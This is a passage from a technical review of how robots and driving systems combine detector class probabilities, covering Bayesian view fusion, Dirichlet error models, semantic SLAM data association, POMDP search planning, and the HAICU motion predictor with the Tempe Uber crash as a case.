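Suppose the robot gives a door a probability of 0.5, and its detector then reports a score that is three times as likely if the door is real. If that view is treated as independent, the probability rises to 0.75. If the robot has not moved, a is 0 and the probability stays at 0.5. If it has moved 0.3 m, a is 0.1 and the probability rises to 0.525. Ten such steps with the same score bring it to 0.71, about the same as a single view after moving 3 m. Treating those ten views as independent would give 0.99998.

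A second version learns from data how similarity between scores falls with distance. Velez and colleagues tested it in simulations with a planner that chooses where to look. In a building with two real signs and two false ones, 93% of the signs the robot accepted were real, and it found 72% of the real signs. For a planner that treated views as independent, the figures were 54% and 43%. With a single sign, the two planners were nearly equal. The simple version did better than the independent planner with one door, but with four doors its precision was lower (53% against 70%) and its recall higher (76% against 66%). The planners also searched for routes differently, so the correlation model may not account for all of these differences.

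Newer mapping systems use the same idea. *EvidMTL* (2025) gives repeated measurements from similar viewpoints less weight when it updates a voxel. *E2-BKI* (2025) instead gives reliable predictions more weight, and reports the best Brier scores among the methods it compared on two outdoor datasets. *Voxeland* (2024) adds up network outputs as evidence instead of multiplying them, but its object-level scores come from only three ScanNet scans.

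### Modelling the classifier's errors

The updates so far use the classifier's probabilities as given, correcting only for the training frequencies. Another approach treats the classifier's output as a measurement and learns which outputs it tends to produce for each true class. This gives the likelihood directly, so the scores don't need to be calibrated or divided by the training frequencies.

A Dirichlet distribution suits this purpose because it is a distribution over lists of positive numbers that sum to 1. Omidshafiei and colleagues use a simple form with one parameter θ for each class. For three classes, if the true class is c and the classifier gives it probability x_c, the likelihood of the output is

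(θ_c + 1)(θ_c + 2) × x_c^θ_c

A large θ means that the classifier is usually confident about that class. In their example the three classes have θ values of 1, 6 and 20. If the classifier gives 1/3 to every class and the classes are equally common, the results are:

| True class | θ | Likelihood of an even output | Belief after one view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.077 | 0.04 |
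| 3 | 20 | 0.0000001 | 0.00 |

An output that seems uninformative implies a 96% probability that the object belongs to class 1, because the classifier is rarely so undecided about objects in the other classes. The standard Bayes update would leave the probability of each class at 1/3.

Their method estimates the θ values from unlabelled outputs by random sampling. It also links the classes, so that if poor lighting makes one class hard to recognise, the estimated noise for the others also rises. In simulation, it identified the class correctly in every trial after ten views, while voting, averaging and the standard update generally needed four to five times as many views to do as well. This test favoured the method, because the simulated outputs had the kind of noise it assumes.

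A test on a flying drone is more convincing but small. Omidshafiei and colleagues trained a classifier on 100 well-lit photographs of each of three small vehicles, then changed the lighting and background. With a quadrotor in view, the classifier's raw probabilities were nearly equal. The standard update assigned a high probability to a different vehicle, and its probability for the right class approached zero. The new method identified the quadrotor correctly after seven images. For the two easier vehicles, both methods gave almost the same results.

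*Autonomous Search of Semantic Objects in Unknown Environments* (Qian, Fu and Xiao, 2023) uses a fuller model for a robot that searches buildings. Each true class has its own Dirichlet parameters, one for each score that the detector YOLOv3 reports, so the model can represent typical confusions between classes. Suppose the parameters for pedestrian, cyclist and signpost scores are (8, 2, 1) when the object is a pedestrian and (4, 5, 1) when it is a cyclist. For an output of (0.60, 0.35, 0.05), the likelihoods are 7.1 for a pedestrian and 8.2 for a cyclist. If both classes are equally common, the object is slightly more likely to be a cyclist even though the top label is "pedestrian", because a real pedestrian seldom receives such a high cyclist score.

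This extra detail requires many parameters, 6,400 for a detector with 80 classes, so rare classes pose the same problem as in Dirichlet calibration. YOLOv3 scores each class separately, so a user has to rescale the scores to sum to 1 before a Dirichlet model can use them. Rescaling discards the scores' overall level.

Both Dirichlet models multiply the likelihoods of successive views, so neither prevents double counting. In the three-class example, a second copy of the even output would raise the belief in class 1 from 96% to 99.9%. A user can combine a Dirichlet likelihood with Velez and colleagues' discount for nearby views, because the two deal with different errors.

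### Deciding which detections belong together

All these rules assume that the views show the same object. If a program assigns a cyclist's detections to a nearby pedestrian, a better rule for combining them will only make it more confident in the wrong result. Matching detections to objects is especially hard for a robot that builds a map while estimating its own position, a task called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), because its position errors can be larger than the gap between two chairs.

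The usual method matches each detection to the most probable object on the map and keeps that match. Doherty, Baxter and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Data Association via Mixture Models for Robust Semantic SLAM*, warn that one wrong match can move the estimated positions of the robot and the objects far from the truth. Their method keeps several possible matches, so it can switch to a better one when later evidence supports it. One possibility it keeps is that the detection matches nothing on the map, and including this brought the largest improvement in tests with noisy movement data and wrong labels.

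Canh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BPDA-GMM*, extend this approach to maps that grow as the robot finds new objects. For each detection, the program first lists the known objects that have the same top label and a plausible position. It then computes a weight for each one and for a new object:

weight of known object j ∝ n_j × P(position | j) × P(label | class of j)
weight of a new object ∝ α × P(position | new object)

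Here n_j is the number of earlier detections matched to object j, and α sets how readily the program adds objects. The label term comes from a confusion matrix, a table of how often the detector reports each label for each true class.

Suppose a detected chair could be either of two known chairs or a new object. The first known chair has 20 earlier detections, and its position and label terms multiply to 0.2. The second has 5 earlier detections, and its terms multiply to 0.6. Multiplying each product by the number of detections gives weights of 4 and 3. For a new object, multiplying α = 0.5 by a position term of 0.01 gives a weight of 0.005. The probabilities are therefore 57%, 43% and 0.1%. The first chair is the most probable match, although the second fits three times as well. This result is questionable, because a chair may have many earlier detections only because the camera was pointed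 at it for longer.

Canh and colleagues tested the method on a drone recording of an indoor space with 84 objects. The method mapped 77 objects, with a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 0.73. A rival method that tracks many complete sets of matches had a slightly higher recall (0.75) but a lower precision (0.64), and it mapped 101 objects, many of them duplicates. On one simulated route, replacing the match probabilities with firm choices raised the error in the robot's estimated path from 3.0 to 3.6 m and lowered the share of correctly classified objects from 62% to 51%.

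The first step of the method discards useful class probabilities. If a detector gives an object 0.51 for chair and 0.49 for sofa in one image and the reverse in the next, the second detection can't match the object that the first one created, however well their positions agree. Comparing the full lists of probabilities would allow the match.

Once the program has a match probability w, it can weight the class update by w. The new belief is w times the belief that would follow if the match were right, plus (1 − w) times the old belief. For example, if a correctly matched view would raise the probability of a cyclist from 0.5 to 0.75, and the match probability is 0.57, the new probability is 0.57 × 0.75 + 0.43 × 0.5 ≈ 0.64.

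## How does a planner act on what an object might be?

A planner can keep a belief about what an object is, update it after every image, and choose the action with the best expected result over the next several steps, which may be to look again. The main difficulty is turning an image into an update. A designer can summarise the detector by how often it is right and wrong, or put its class probabilities directly into the belief. Both approaches have worked in simulation, but none of the main experiments isolates the gain from using full class probabilities instead of the top label.

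### Planning with a belief

The standard model for this kind of problem is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It has these parts:

- states s, the situations the world might be in
- actions a, and a transition model T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′
- rewards, which are negative for costs
- observations z, and an observation model O(z | s′), the probability of observing z in state s′
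- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

The planner never learns the state for certain. It holds a belief b(s) and updates it after each action and observation:

b′(s′) ∝ O(z | s′) × Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum predicts how the world has changed since the last step, and the observation model then adjusts that prediction. A solver searches for a policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards, where a policy is a rule that gives an action for every belief. This extends the expected-cost rule to a sequence of decisions, so an action can be worth taking for the information it provides.

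*Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (Schäfers, Krale and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car at a junction. A camera shows the traffic light and a microphone may pick up an ambulance. In the simulation, a green light stays green with probability 0.6 at each step and otherwise turns red. The penalty is 1 for waiting and 100 for crossing on red. If the car's belief assigned probability 1 to green a step ago, it assigns 0.6 to green and 0.4 to red before the next image.

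To use the next image, the car needs the probability of that exact image for each colour of the light. A colour image 224 pixels square contains 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values. The number of possible images therefore has more than 360,000 digits, and nobody can write down an observation model that covers them all. A planner that plans ahead also has to account for the images it might receive later.

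### Summarising a detector by its error rates

A planner can treat the detector's report, instead of the image, as its observation. The observation model then needs only two numbers for each class, the true-positive rate (how often the detector reports an object that is in view) and the false-positive rate (how often it reports one that is not).

Mangannavar, Fern and Tadepalli (2024) used this method in *Hierarchical Object-Oriented POMDP Planning for Object Rearrangement* for a robot that tidies simulated homes. The robot knows which kinds of object to move and where they belong, but not where they are. The researchers trained a YOLOv10 detector on 10,000 images from the simulator and measured both rates for 47 classes. True-positive rates ranged from 0.015 for a ladle to 0.745 for a plunger.

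The table applies three of their measured pairs to an object with a 0.5 probability of being in view. It leaves out the detection's position, which the full model also uses.

| Object | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Belief after a detection | After one miss | After three misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 0.529 | 0.010 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Book | 0.535 | 0.101 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
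| Apple | 0.065 | 0.002 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

This detector misses 93% of apples, so failing to detect one is almost no evidence that there is no apple. A planner that assumed an object was absent whenever the detector didn't report it would stop looking for apples far too soon.

The three-miss column assumes that misses are independent. If something hides part of the mug, three images from the same spot will probably all miss it, so the belief should fall much less than the column shows. Mangannavar and colleagues report this failure in their own system, where several misses lower the belief in a location and the planner is then unlikely to go back there.

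They compared the planner with a simpler robot that updates its belief in the same way but follows a fixed rule. It explores until some object's location has a probability above 70%, then fetches that object. These are the percentages of objects that each robot put in the right place:

| Test | POMDP planner | 70% rule | POMDP planner with perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 objects, 1 room | 71 | 58 | 87 |
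| 5 objects, 2 rooms | 68 | 61 | 81 |
| 10 objects, 2 rooms | 65 | 44 | 78 |
| 20 objects, 3–4 rooms | 55 | 18 | 74 |

Both robots update their beliefs in the same way, so the gap in their performance measures the value of planning, not of keeping probabilities. Part of the gap may be unrelated to perception, because the fixed rule cannot handle a destination that another object already occupies, and the test scenes appear to have included such cases.

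### What fixed rates leave out

A planner that uses fixed rates treats a mug detected with a score of 0.95 the same as one with a score of 0.3. *OpenGuide* (2025), a system that helps people with visual impairments find objects indoors, likewise reduces each camera image to "detected" or "not detected". Fixed rates also hold only for one score cutoff and for conditions like those they were measured in.

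Some planners let the detector's rates vary. *Online Planning for Sparse Ground Target Search from a High-Altitude UAV* (2026) plans for a drone whose detector's reliability depends on image scale. It keeps separate rates for each range of scales and starts each one from a prior count. For instance, a prior worth eight hits and two misses gives a true-positive rate of 0.8. If the detector then finds 3 of 10 targets at that scale, the estimate becomes 11/20, or 0.55.

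*Retrospective Open-Vocabulary Memory for Long-Term Object Search* (2026) keeps the strength of each detection and also records how well the camera could see the place. Let Λ be the probability of the detector's response if the object is visible, divided by its probability if it is not. Let c be the chance that the object would have been visible had it been there. Under the paper's model, the odds that the object is present are multiplied by

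1 − c + c × Λ

Suppose the belief is 0.5 and a weak response gives Λ = 0.2. The belief falls to 0.17 if the camera had a clear view of the shelf (c = 1), but only to 0.48 if it barely saw the shelf (c = 0.1).

*Language-Conditioned Observation Models for Visual Object Search* (Nguyen, Hrosinkov and colleagues, 2023) uses the detector's score on each image to set the true-positive rate and position error that the planner assumes. The rate is 0.7 with a small error for high scores, and 0.5 with a larger error for low scores. In simulated rooms with 30 target objects, the robot found 66% of them, compared with 46% when it used fixed rates measured in the same rooms. Even this rough split into high and low confidence was useful, although the scores were not calibrated and some exceeded 1.

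A second detector, ViLD, reported the target in 88% of the images that did not contain it, so its reports were weak evidence that the target was in view. Using the score to set the assumed reliability raised the share of objects found from 30% to 58%. Nguyen and colleagues used the scores only to update beliefs after real images. When the planner looked ahead, it used fixed rates, because predicting a future score would have required generating a future image.

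A belief also keeps a robot from ending its search at the first false detection. Taioli, Giuliari and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Active Visual Search with Monte Carlo planning under Uncertain Detections*, modified a planner that stopped as soon as the detector reported the target. Their version accumulated evidence for each location and stopped only when the evidence for one location passed a threshold. Across eight homes, this change alone raised the success rate from 40% to 49% but lengthened the average successful search from 41 steps to 49. Also changing how the planner stores its belief raised the success rate to 54% and shortened the average successful search to 39 steps.

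Their update is only loosely Bayesian. After a miss, it shifts probability away from the visible locations according to the detector's F1 score, an average of precision and recall. Precision depends on how common the object is in the test images, so F1 cannot replace the miss and false-alarm rates that a Bayesian update needs. After a detection, the rule as written gives every location outside the camera's view a probability of zero. Later updates only multiply that zero, so they can never raise it. Setting a small minimum probability for each location would avoid this.

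### Putting class probabilities into the belief

Schäfers and colleagues replace the unknown observation model with the output of an image classifier, f(s′ | image). When images are the only observations, the update is

b′(s′) ∝ f(s′ | image) × Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Suppose the car was certain that the light was green, and the next image shows a light partly covered by snow. The car predicts 0.6 for green, 0.4 for red and 0 for yellow, because a green light never turns yellow in this simulation. The classifier gives 0.5 for green, 0.3 for red and 0.2 for yellow. Multiplying the two probabilities for each colour and rescaling gives 0.71 for green and 0.29 for red. Crossing now has an expected cost of 29, so the car should wait.

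The rule uses the classifier's posterior as if it were a likelihood. This is correct only if every class has the same prior, because dividing by the class prior then changes nothing. Schäfers and colleagues assume a uniform prior, on the grounds that it adds no bias, and prove that their update then equals the standard one if the classifier's probabilities are exact. But the relevant prior is the one the classifier learned from its training images, so a user whose training classes are uneven should divide the posterior by that prior.

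Each additional sensor adds a factor. For the microphone, the car multiplies each state's probability by the probability of the sound it heard, given that state. This requires the image to depend only on one part of the state, the colour of the light, and not on whether an ambulance is coming.

The method sets aside some labelled photographs for planning. When the planner simulates arriving at a red light, it samples a photograph of a red light and uses the classifier's output for it, so the plan allows for the classifier's typical mistakes. *Epistemic Uncertainty Aware Semantic Localization and Mapping* (2021) instead trains a model to predict the classifier's output, and how uncertain that output will be, from the object's class and the angle of view, so it needs no images at this stage.

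### Results in three simulated environments

Schäfers and colleagues tested the method in three small environments:

- **Intersection** is the junction with the traffic light and the ambulance, and uses real photographs of traffic lights.
- **FlowerGrid** is a grid of 25 cells, each with its own species of flower. The agent sees a photograph of the species in its current cell and has to work out where it is, pick one target flower, avoid poisonous ones and reach a goal.
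- **FrozenLake** is a 4 × 4 or 8 × 8 grid with holes in the ice, where the agent sees an image of its position.

The classifiers were more than 80% accurate on test images. Most of the planners used HSVI, an established POMDP solver, with 300 seconds to compute a policy. The scores are average discounted rewards over 1,000 runs, and higher is better:

| Method | Intersection | FlowerGrid | FrozenLake 4 × 4 | FrozenLake 8 × 8 |
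|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect perception | −3.32 | 57.8 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Perception-Based Beliefs | −3.57 | 56.6 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Each image's prediction alone as the belief | −3.41 | 45.1 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Deep reinforcement learning from classifier outputs | −4.03 | 40.1 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Deep reinforcement learning from images | −6.35 | 34.5 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| No perception | −15.4 | 24.3 | 0.45 | 0.23 |

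In FlowerGrid, Perception-Based Beliefs closed 96% of the gap between no perception and perfect perception, while using each image's prediction alone closed 62%. The flower classifier was the least accurate of the three, so it helped to remember where the agent had been. An agent that was in the top left corner a moment ago cannot now be in the bottom right, even if the classifier places it there.

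In the other two environments, remembering earlier images did not help, and at the junction the single-image method scored slightly higher. The evidence that the method outperforms its closest rival therefore comes from one environment out of three.

The experiments also had no baseline that put only the top label into the same belief update, and none that used error rates measured for each class. Both comparisons matter for choosing the detector's output. The FlowerGrid result supports combining predictions over time but does not show that the probabilities of the runner-up classes contributed to the gain.

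### Discounting doubtful predictions

A classifier's probabilities can be wrong, so Schäfers and colleagues tried two ways of giving uncertain predictions less influence. Both use an uncertainty score u between 0 and 1, which they usually obtained with Monte Carlo dropout.

The threshold method keeps the prediction if u is at most a chosen limit, normally 0.1, and otherwise replaces it with equal probabilities for all classes. Equal probabilities leave the predicted belief unchanged, so the planner in effect ignores the image. The weighting method mixes the two:

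adjusted probability = u × (1 / number of classes) + (1 − u) × f

It also ignores the image if u is 0.5 or more. With u = 0.3, a prediction of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 becomes 0.66, 0.21 and 0.14.

On clean images, neither method improved much on the plain update. The threshold lowered the score from 56.6 to 52.3 in FlowerGrid and from −3.57 to −4.47 at the junction. The plain update already discounts uncertain predictions, because nearly even probabilities hardly change the belief. A further discount therefore helps only if the classifier is overconfident.

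Schäfers and colleagues then added black and white specks to some of the images, enough to cut the classifier's accuracy on them to about 40%. When many images were noisy, a stricter threshold helped at the junction but hurt in FlowerGrid, where the plain update did best. They suggest that even when the flower classifier's confidence was low, it put most of the probability on only a few of the many species.

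Suppose the detector gives 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 to three species and zero to the other 22. Although its top probability is low, this prediction rules out 22 of the 25 cells, and the agent's recent movements may determine which of the remaining three is right. For a traffic light with three colours, the same probabilities are close to even and rule out nothing, so ignoring them loses little information. A discount should therefore depend on both how much the prediction narrows the possibilities and how high its top probability is.

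Both methods failed when the classifier was confident but wrong. The traffic-light classifier often gave a high probability to the wrong colour in a noisy image. The uncertainty score was then low, so the planner used the prediction at nearly full strength. If the classifier gives 0.99 to green and 0.01 to red when the light is red, the update multiplies the odds in favour of green by 99. All versions of the method lost more at the junction than in the other environments, although the threshold version still beat the planner without perception in every test.

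Ordinary calibration did not prevent this. Schäfers and colleagues had calibrated each classifier with temperature scaling, and for traffic lights the best temperature was 0.961, which makes predictions slightly more confident. The noise test was also easier than real use in one respect, because the images set aside for planning contained the same share of noisy examples as the test images. The planner could therefore account for the noise, which would not be possible for a car in its first snowstorm.

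### Looking again before acting

A POMDP treats looking again as an action with a penalty, and the planner chooses it when the value of the information is greater than that penalty. In the search task of Nguyen and colleagues, a look reduces the reward by 1 and a move reduces it by 2. Declaring that the object is in a particular place adds 1,000 if right and subtracts 1,000 if wrong.

Suppose the robot thinks a mug is on a table with probability 0.6. It can either declare the mug found, for a reward of 1,000 if it is right and −1,000 if it is wrong, or give up for a reward of 0. Declaring now has an expected reward of 0.6 × 1,000 − 0.4 × 1,000 = 200. If the robot first looks with a detector that reports the mug 70% of the time when it is there and 8% of the time when it is not, it can declare only after a detection and otherwise give up. Its expected reward then rises to 387, after subtracting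 1 for the look.

Planning several steps ahead matters because a robot may have to move before it can get a useful view. Walking around a cupboard reveals nothing by itself, but the next image may then settle what the object is. A planner that evaluates one action at a time would find no benefit in the walk. Planning this way also assumes that each new image adds information. Nguyen and colleagues warn that their planner treats repeated images from one spot as independent, so it can become certain of an object's class just by taking more of them.

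Some robots use a simpler method than probabilities. In *Seeing is Believing* (2025), each fact in the robot's plan has one of three values, which a vision-language model estimates from camera images. The planner can include actions that gather information. The robot completed more tasks than versions that did not plan for missing information.

*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty* (Wu and Yu, 2025) describes a robot arm that stacks objects on a table. A network estimates the probability of relations such as "the cup is on the box". The planner treats a relation as true if its probability is above 0.7, false if it is below 0.3, and uncertain in between. If the plan depends on an uncertain relation, the robot moves its camera closer or pushes an obstacle aside, then plans again.

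All the tests were simulated, with 50 trials for each of three stacking goals. The robot succeeded in 136 of 150 trials (90.7%) with these extra actions and in 129 of 150 (86.0%) without them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Elsewhere, the paper reports a benefit of 10 percentage points in a separate test with household objects, and a benefit of 15 points without naming the test.

Wu and Yu also varied the threshold:

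| Threshold | Extra looks or pushes per trial | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 82% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 88% |
| 0.7 | 1.1 | 90.7% |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 85% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 78% |

Success fell at high thresholds, which Wu and Yu attribute to too much looking. They derive a formula for the best threshold, 1/b, where b describes how quickly success rises with the threshold. They fit b = 4.73 and report a best threshold of 0.73, close to the 0.7 they used. But 1/4.73 is 0.21, so the formula does not support their choice.

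A fixed threshold is also the same for a sponge and a full glass, although a mistake with the glass would be worse. The extra actions are also risky on a real robot. Wu and Yu note that pushing an obstacle can damage it, and that their simulated arm never dropped anything.

### Many objects and long plans

The size of a full belief grows exponentially with the number of objects. If each of 20 objects could be in any of 400 places, there are 400^20, or about 10^52, possible arrangements. Mangannavar et al. and Nguyen et al. build on a method that keeps a separate belief for each object, which takes 20 × 400 = 8,000 numbers for 20 objects and 400 more for each further object. Keeping separate beliefs about class also reduces storage. If each of the 20 objects could belong to any of five classes, there are about 95 trillion combinations, but 20 separate lists need only 100 numbers.

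The saving depends on the objects being independent, and Mangannavar and colleagues say that this assumption fails in clutter. A large box can hide a mug, so failing to see the mug in a place is weaker evidence that it isn't there if the box is in front. Separate beliefs also cannot express the link between two similar mugs. If the robot becomes sure that a detection came from one of them, that detection is no longer evidence about the other.

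Looking ahead takes a lot of computation, even with a compact belief. With five actions and three possible observations at each step, a plan 12 steps deep has 15^12, or about 130 trillion, branches. Most of these planners therefore use Monte Carlo tree search, which draws a possible state from the belief, simulates a sequence of actions and observations, and repeats this many times, concentrating on the actions that have done well so far. Nguyen and colleagues allowed 10 seconds of planning per action, which is acceptable for finding a mug but far too slow for deciding whether to brake.

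Planners that store the belief as a set of sampled states can also lose the target's true location, because a location that no sample represents may never return to the belief. Taioli and colleagues fixed this by drawing new samples from every location that the robot had not yet seen. This raised the success rate from 67% to 79% with perfect detection, but only from 40% to 44% with the real detector. The gain was probably smaller in part because the method drops a location after one look, even if the detector missed the target there.

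Planning in larger steps reduces the work. Mangannavar and colleagues' planner chooses goals such as "put the mug on the shelf" and leaves the individual movements to other programs. In the one-room test it completed 49% of scenes, compared with 13% when it planned every movement itself. Looking only one step ahead reduced the figure to 8%. Even with larger steps, the average run took 1.6 minutes with five objects in one room and about 28 minutes with 20 objects in three or four rooms.

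## Does passing on class probabilities improve motion prediction and driving?

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test vehicle hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but its software repeatedly changed her class and never predicted that she would walk into its lane. One possible remedy is to pass the full class probabilities to the software that predicts motion. In the main experiment on real driving data, this reduced the average prediction error by only 4 cm compared with one-hot labels, and the gain came from a small number of objects of unknown class. There is little evidence about the effect on driving, because the simulations in the main driving study supplied no class probabilities.

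### The Tempe crash

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the crash. Uber's software predicted an object's path from its recent positions and from a goal that depended on its class. For example, it assumed a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. If the class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. An object classified as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary.

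The car was in the right-hand lane, travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h), and the woman was crossing from its left:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the left lane and stationary |
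| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each wrong class led the system to predict a wrong goal for her, and each time the class changed, the system discarded the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. She had just entered the left lane 3.9 seconds before impact and was partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact. Extending her track in a straight line would probably have predicted the collision in time for the car to brake.

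It is less clear that class probabilities would have helped. The software had no goal for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, although it could sometimes infer such a path from the object's speed if it consistently classified the object as a pedestrian. Weighting the goals for "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" by their probabilities would have produced a mixture of wrong paths. The NTSB's timeline lists only the chosen class at each moment, so it doesn't show the probability the software assigned to "pedestrian".

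Uber later addressed the prediction problem more directly by changing the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. When Uber simulated the crash with a newer version, the software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time.

The NTSB named the human operator's inattention, not classification, as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. The contributing factors were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency. The NTSB also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

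After detecting an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. If full braking could no longer prevent a collision, it did not brake hard even to reduce the speed of impact. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during tests because of possible radar interference. Better motion prediction was therefore one of several changes that might have saved the pedestrian.

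### How HAICU uses class probabilities

Knowing that an object exists is enough for some planners, such as Taş and Stiller's, to prepare for braking, but predicting its path usually requires some idea of its class. *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues, 2021) introduced HAICU, a motion predictor that receives the full class probabilities. It builds on Trajectron++, an established predictor that assumes each road user's class is known.

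At each time step, HAICU joins two lists of numbers for every road user. One contains its position, velocity and acceleration, and the other contains its class probabilities. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, reads up to two seconds of this history. A similar network reads the histories of nearby road users, including their class probabilities. HAICU then predicts a distribution over future paths:

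p(y | x, c) = Σ_z p(y | x, z, c) × p(z | x, c)

Here y is the future path, x the past movements and c the class probabilities. The variable z is one of 25 patterns of behaviour, which the network learns from data without labels for them. For each pattern, the network predicts a normal distribution over the object's velocity at each step and converts this into a distribution over positions.

HAICU also uses the same network weights for every class, whereas Trajectron++ has separate components for different classes. A change from "vehicle" to "bicycle" therefore changes some of HAICU's inputs, but the network still has the object's earlier movements. This design would have avoided the loss of history in Tempe even with one-hot labels as inputs.

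A simpler way to use class probabilities is to make one prediction for each class and weight the predictions:

p(y | x) = Σ_k P(class k) × p(y | x, class k)

Suppose an object is a pedestrian with probability 0.6 and a cyclist with probability 0.4. If a pedestrian would travel about 4 m in the next three seconds and a cyclist about 15 m, the combined prediction puts 60% of the probability near 4 m and 40% near 15 m. With a one-hot pedestrian label, the prediction would leave out the 15 m possibility. Ivanovic and colleagues also tested this approach, using a shared network with a separate output for each class.

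### Class switching and the PUP dataset

The test needed driving data with class probabilities, and the only public dataset that included them at the time was Lyft Level 5, with 1,118 hours of driving in Palo Alto, California. The most probable class changed at least once for 2.1% of its tracked objects. Most changes were to or from "unknown", but 14,500 objects switched between known classes, such as pedestrian and car. By the dataset's own counts, that is about one object in 1,400.

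Ivanovic and colleagues tried replacing each label with the most common one in a half-second window, but this corrected only 1–3% of the switches, so they were not just flicker. They also happened at close range. In one recording, a pedestrian was waiting to cross the street less than 10 m from the car, and the system classified the pedestrian as a car.

Lyft's data put nearly all the probability on one class, even for objects whose class switched, so it contained little uncertainty. Ivanovic and colleagues therefore released PUP (Perceptual Uncertainty in Prediction), a set of 1,637 ten-second scenes from Tokyo. It contains unsmoothed probabilities for 11 classes, recorded ten times a second by the perception system of a fleet of self-driving test cars.

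PUP's probabilities, by contrast, are probably underconfident. The average entropy for cars is 1.10 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms), compared with a maximum of 2.40 for 11 classes, so the top class received a probability of at most 0.76 on average. Yet on a separate set of labelled data from the same region, the system's top class was right 96.8% of the time. HAICU can learn to allow for this because it trains on these probabilities, but a planner that used them directly would overestimate the probability of the runner-up classes.

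### Results on Lyft and PUP

The table shows the average distance between the predicted and actual positions over three seconds, in metres:

| Predictor | Lyft | PUP |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Separate output for each class, weighted by probability | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| HAICU with one-hot labels | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| HAICU with full class probabilities | 0.43 | 0.65 |

The one-hot version separates the effect of the probabilities from that of the new design. On PUP, the design accounts for 6 cm of the improvement over Trajectron++ and the probabilities for 4 cm. On Lyft, where the probabilities were nearly one-hot, they made almost no difference. This is what one would expect if class probabilities help only when they contain real uncertainty.

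Full probabilities also improved the negative log-likelihood (NLL) on PUP from −0.23 to −0.35. NLL scores the whole predicted distribution. Ivanovic and colleagues report the difference as statistically significant. A version that received only the top two classes was also significantly better than the one-hot version, which suggests that much of the useful information was in the second most likely class.

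Making a separate prediction for each class and weighting it by the class's probability did worst of these four methods on PUP, although it is the correct approach under probability theory when the predictions for each class are accurate. Ivanovic and colleagues suggest that this happened because all the outputs were trained to match the same observed path, so they did not come to represent clearly different kinds of movement.

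The results for individual classes weaken the case for full probabilities. These are the average three-second errors on PUP, again in metres:

| Class | Share of objects | Trajectron++ | HAICU, one-hot labels | HAICU, full probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 81.9% | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Large vehicle | 12.4% | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Pedestrian | 4.4% | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Bicycle | 0.8% | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
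| Motorcycle | 0.3% | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

Full probabilities gave slightly better predictions than one-hot labels for cars and bicycles, but worse predictions for large vehicles, pedestrians and motorcycles. The average error over these five classes was 0.61 m with full probabilities and 0.59 m with one-hot labels. The overall advantage of full probabilities comes from a sixth class, "unknown". The overall figures match an unweighted average over the six classes, so unknown objects count as much as cars, although they make up only 0.1% of the dataset. The overall figures imply an error on unknown objects of about 0.9 m with full probabilities and 1.2 m with one-hot labels.

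Class uncertainty probably does not explain this difference. PUP contains only about 200 unknown objects, of which perhaps 30 were in the test scenes. Their average entropy was 0.05 nats, so their class probabilities were almost one-hot. The gain may have come from the class probabilities of nearby road users, from differences in training or from chance. Weighting each class by its share of the dataset gives errors of about 0.58 m with full probabilities, 0.59 m with one-hot labels and 0.61 m for Trajectron++.

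The most worrying result is for pedestrians, whose paths Trajectron++ predicted better than either version of HAICU. This may be partly because the test gave Trajectron++ one fixed class for each object, the class that was most often the most probable during the recording. A car on the road cannot know that class in advance. HAICU also models the motion of all classes in the same way, so improving its predictions for some classes may make them worse for others.

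HAICU's predictions do depend on the class probabilities. When Ivanovic and colleagues set every road user's pedestrian probability to 1 in one scene, HAICU predicted that the cars would move at walking speed. When they gave all classes equal probability, its predictions became more spread out. A wrong one-hot label can therefore cause a large error for an individual object, even if such errors are too rare to affect the average much. In a PUP scene that the researchers chose as an example, full probabilities reduced the average error by 1.9 m for a vehicle whose class was very uncertain. A better test would compare errors only on objects whose top class was wrong or had just changed.

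### Passing on uncertainty about position

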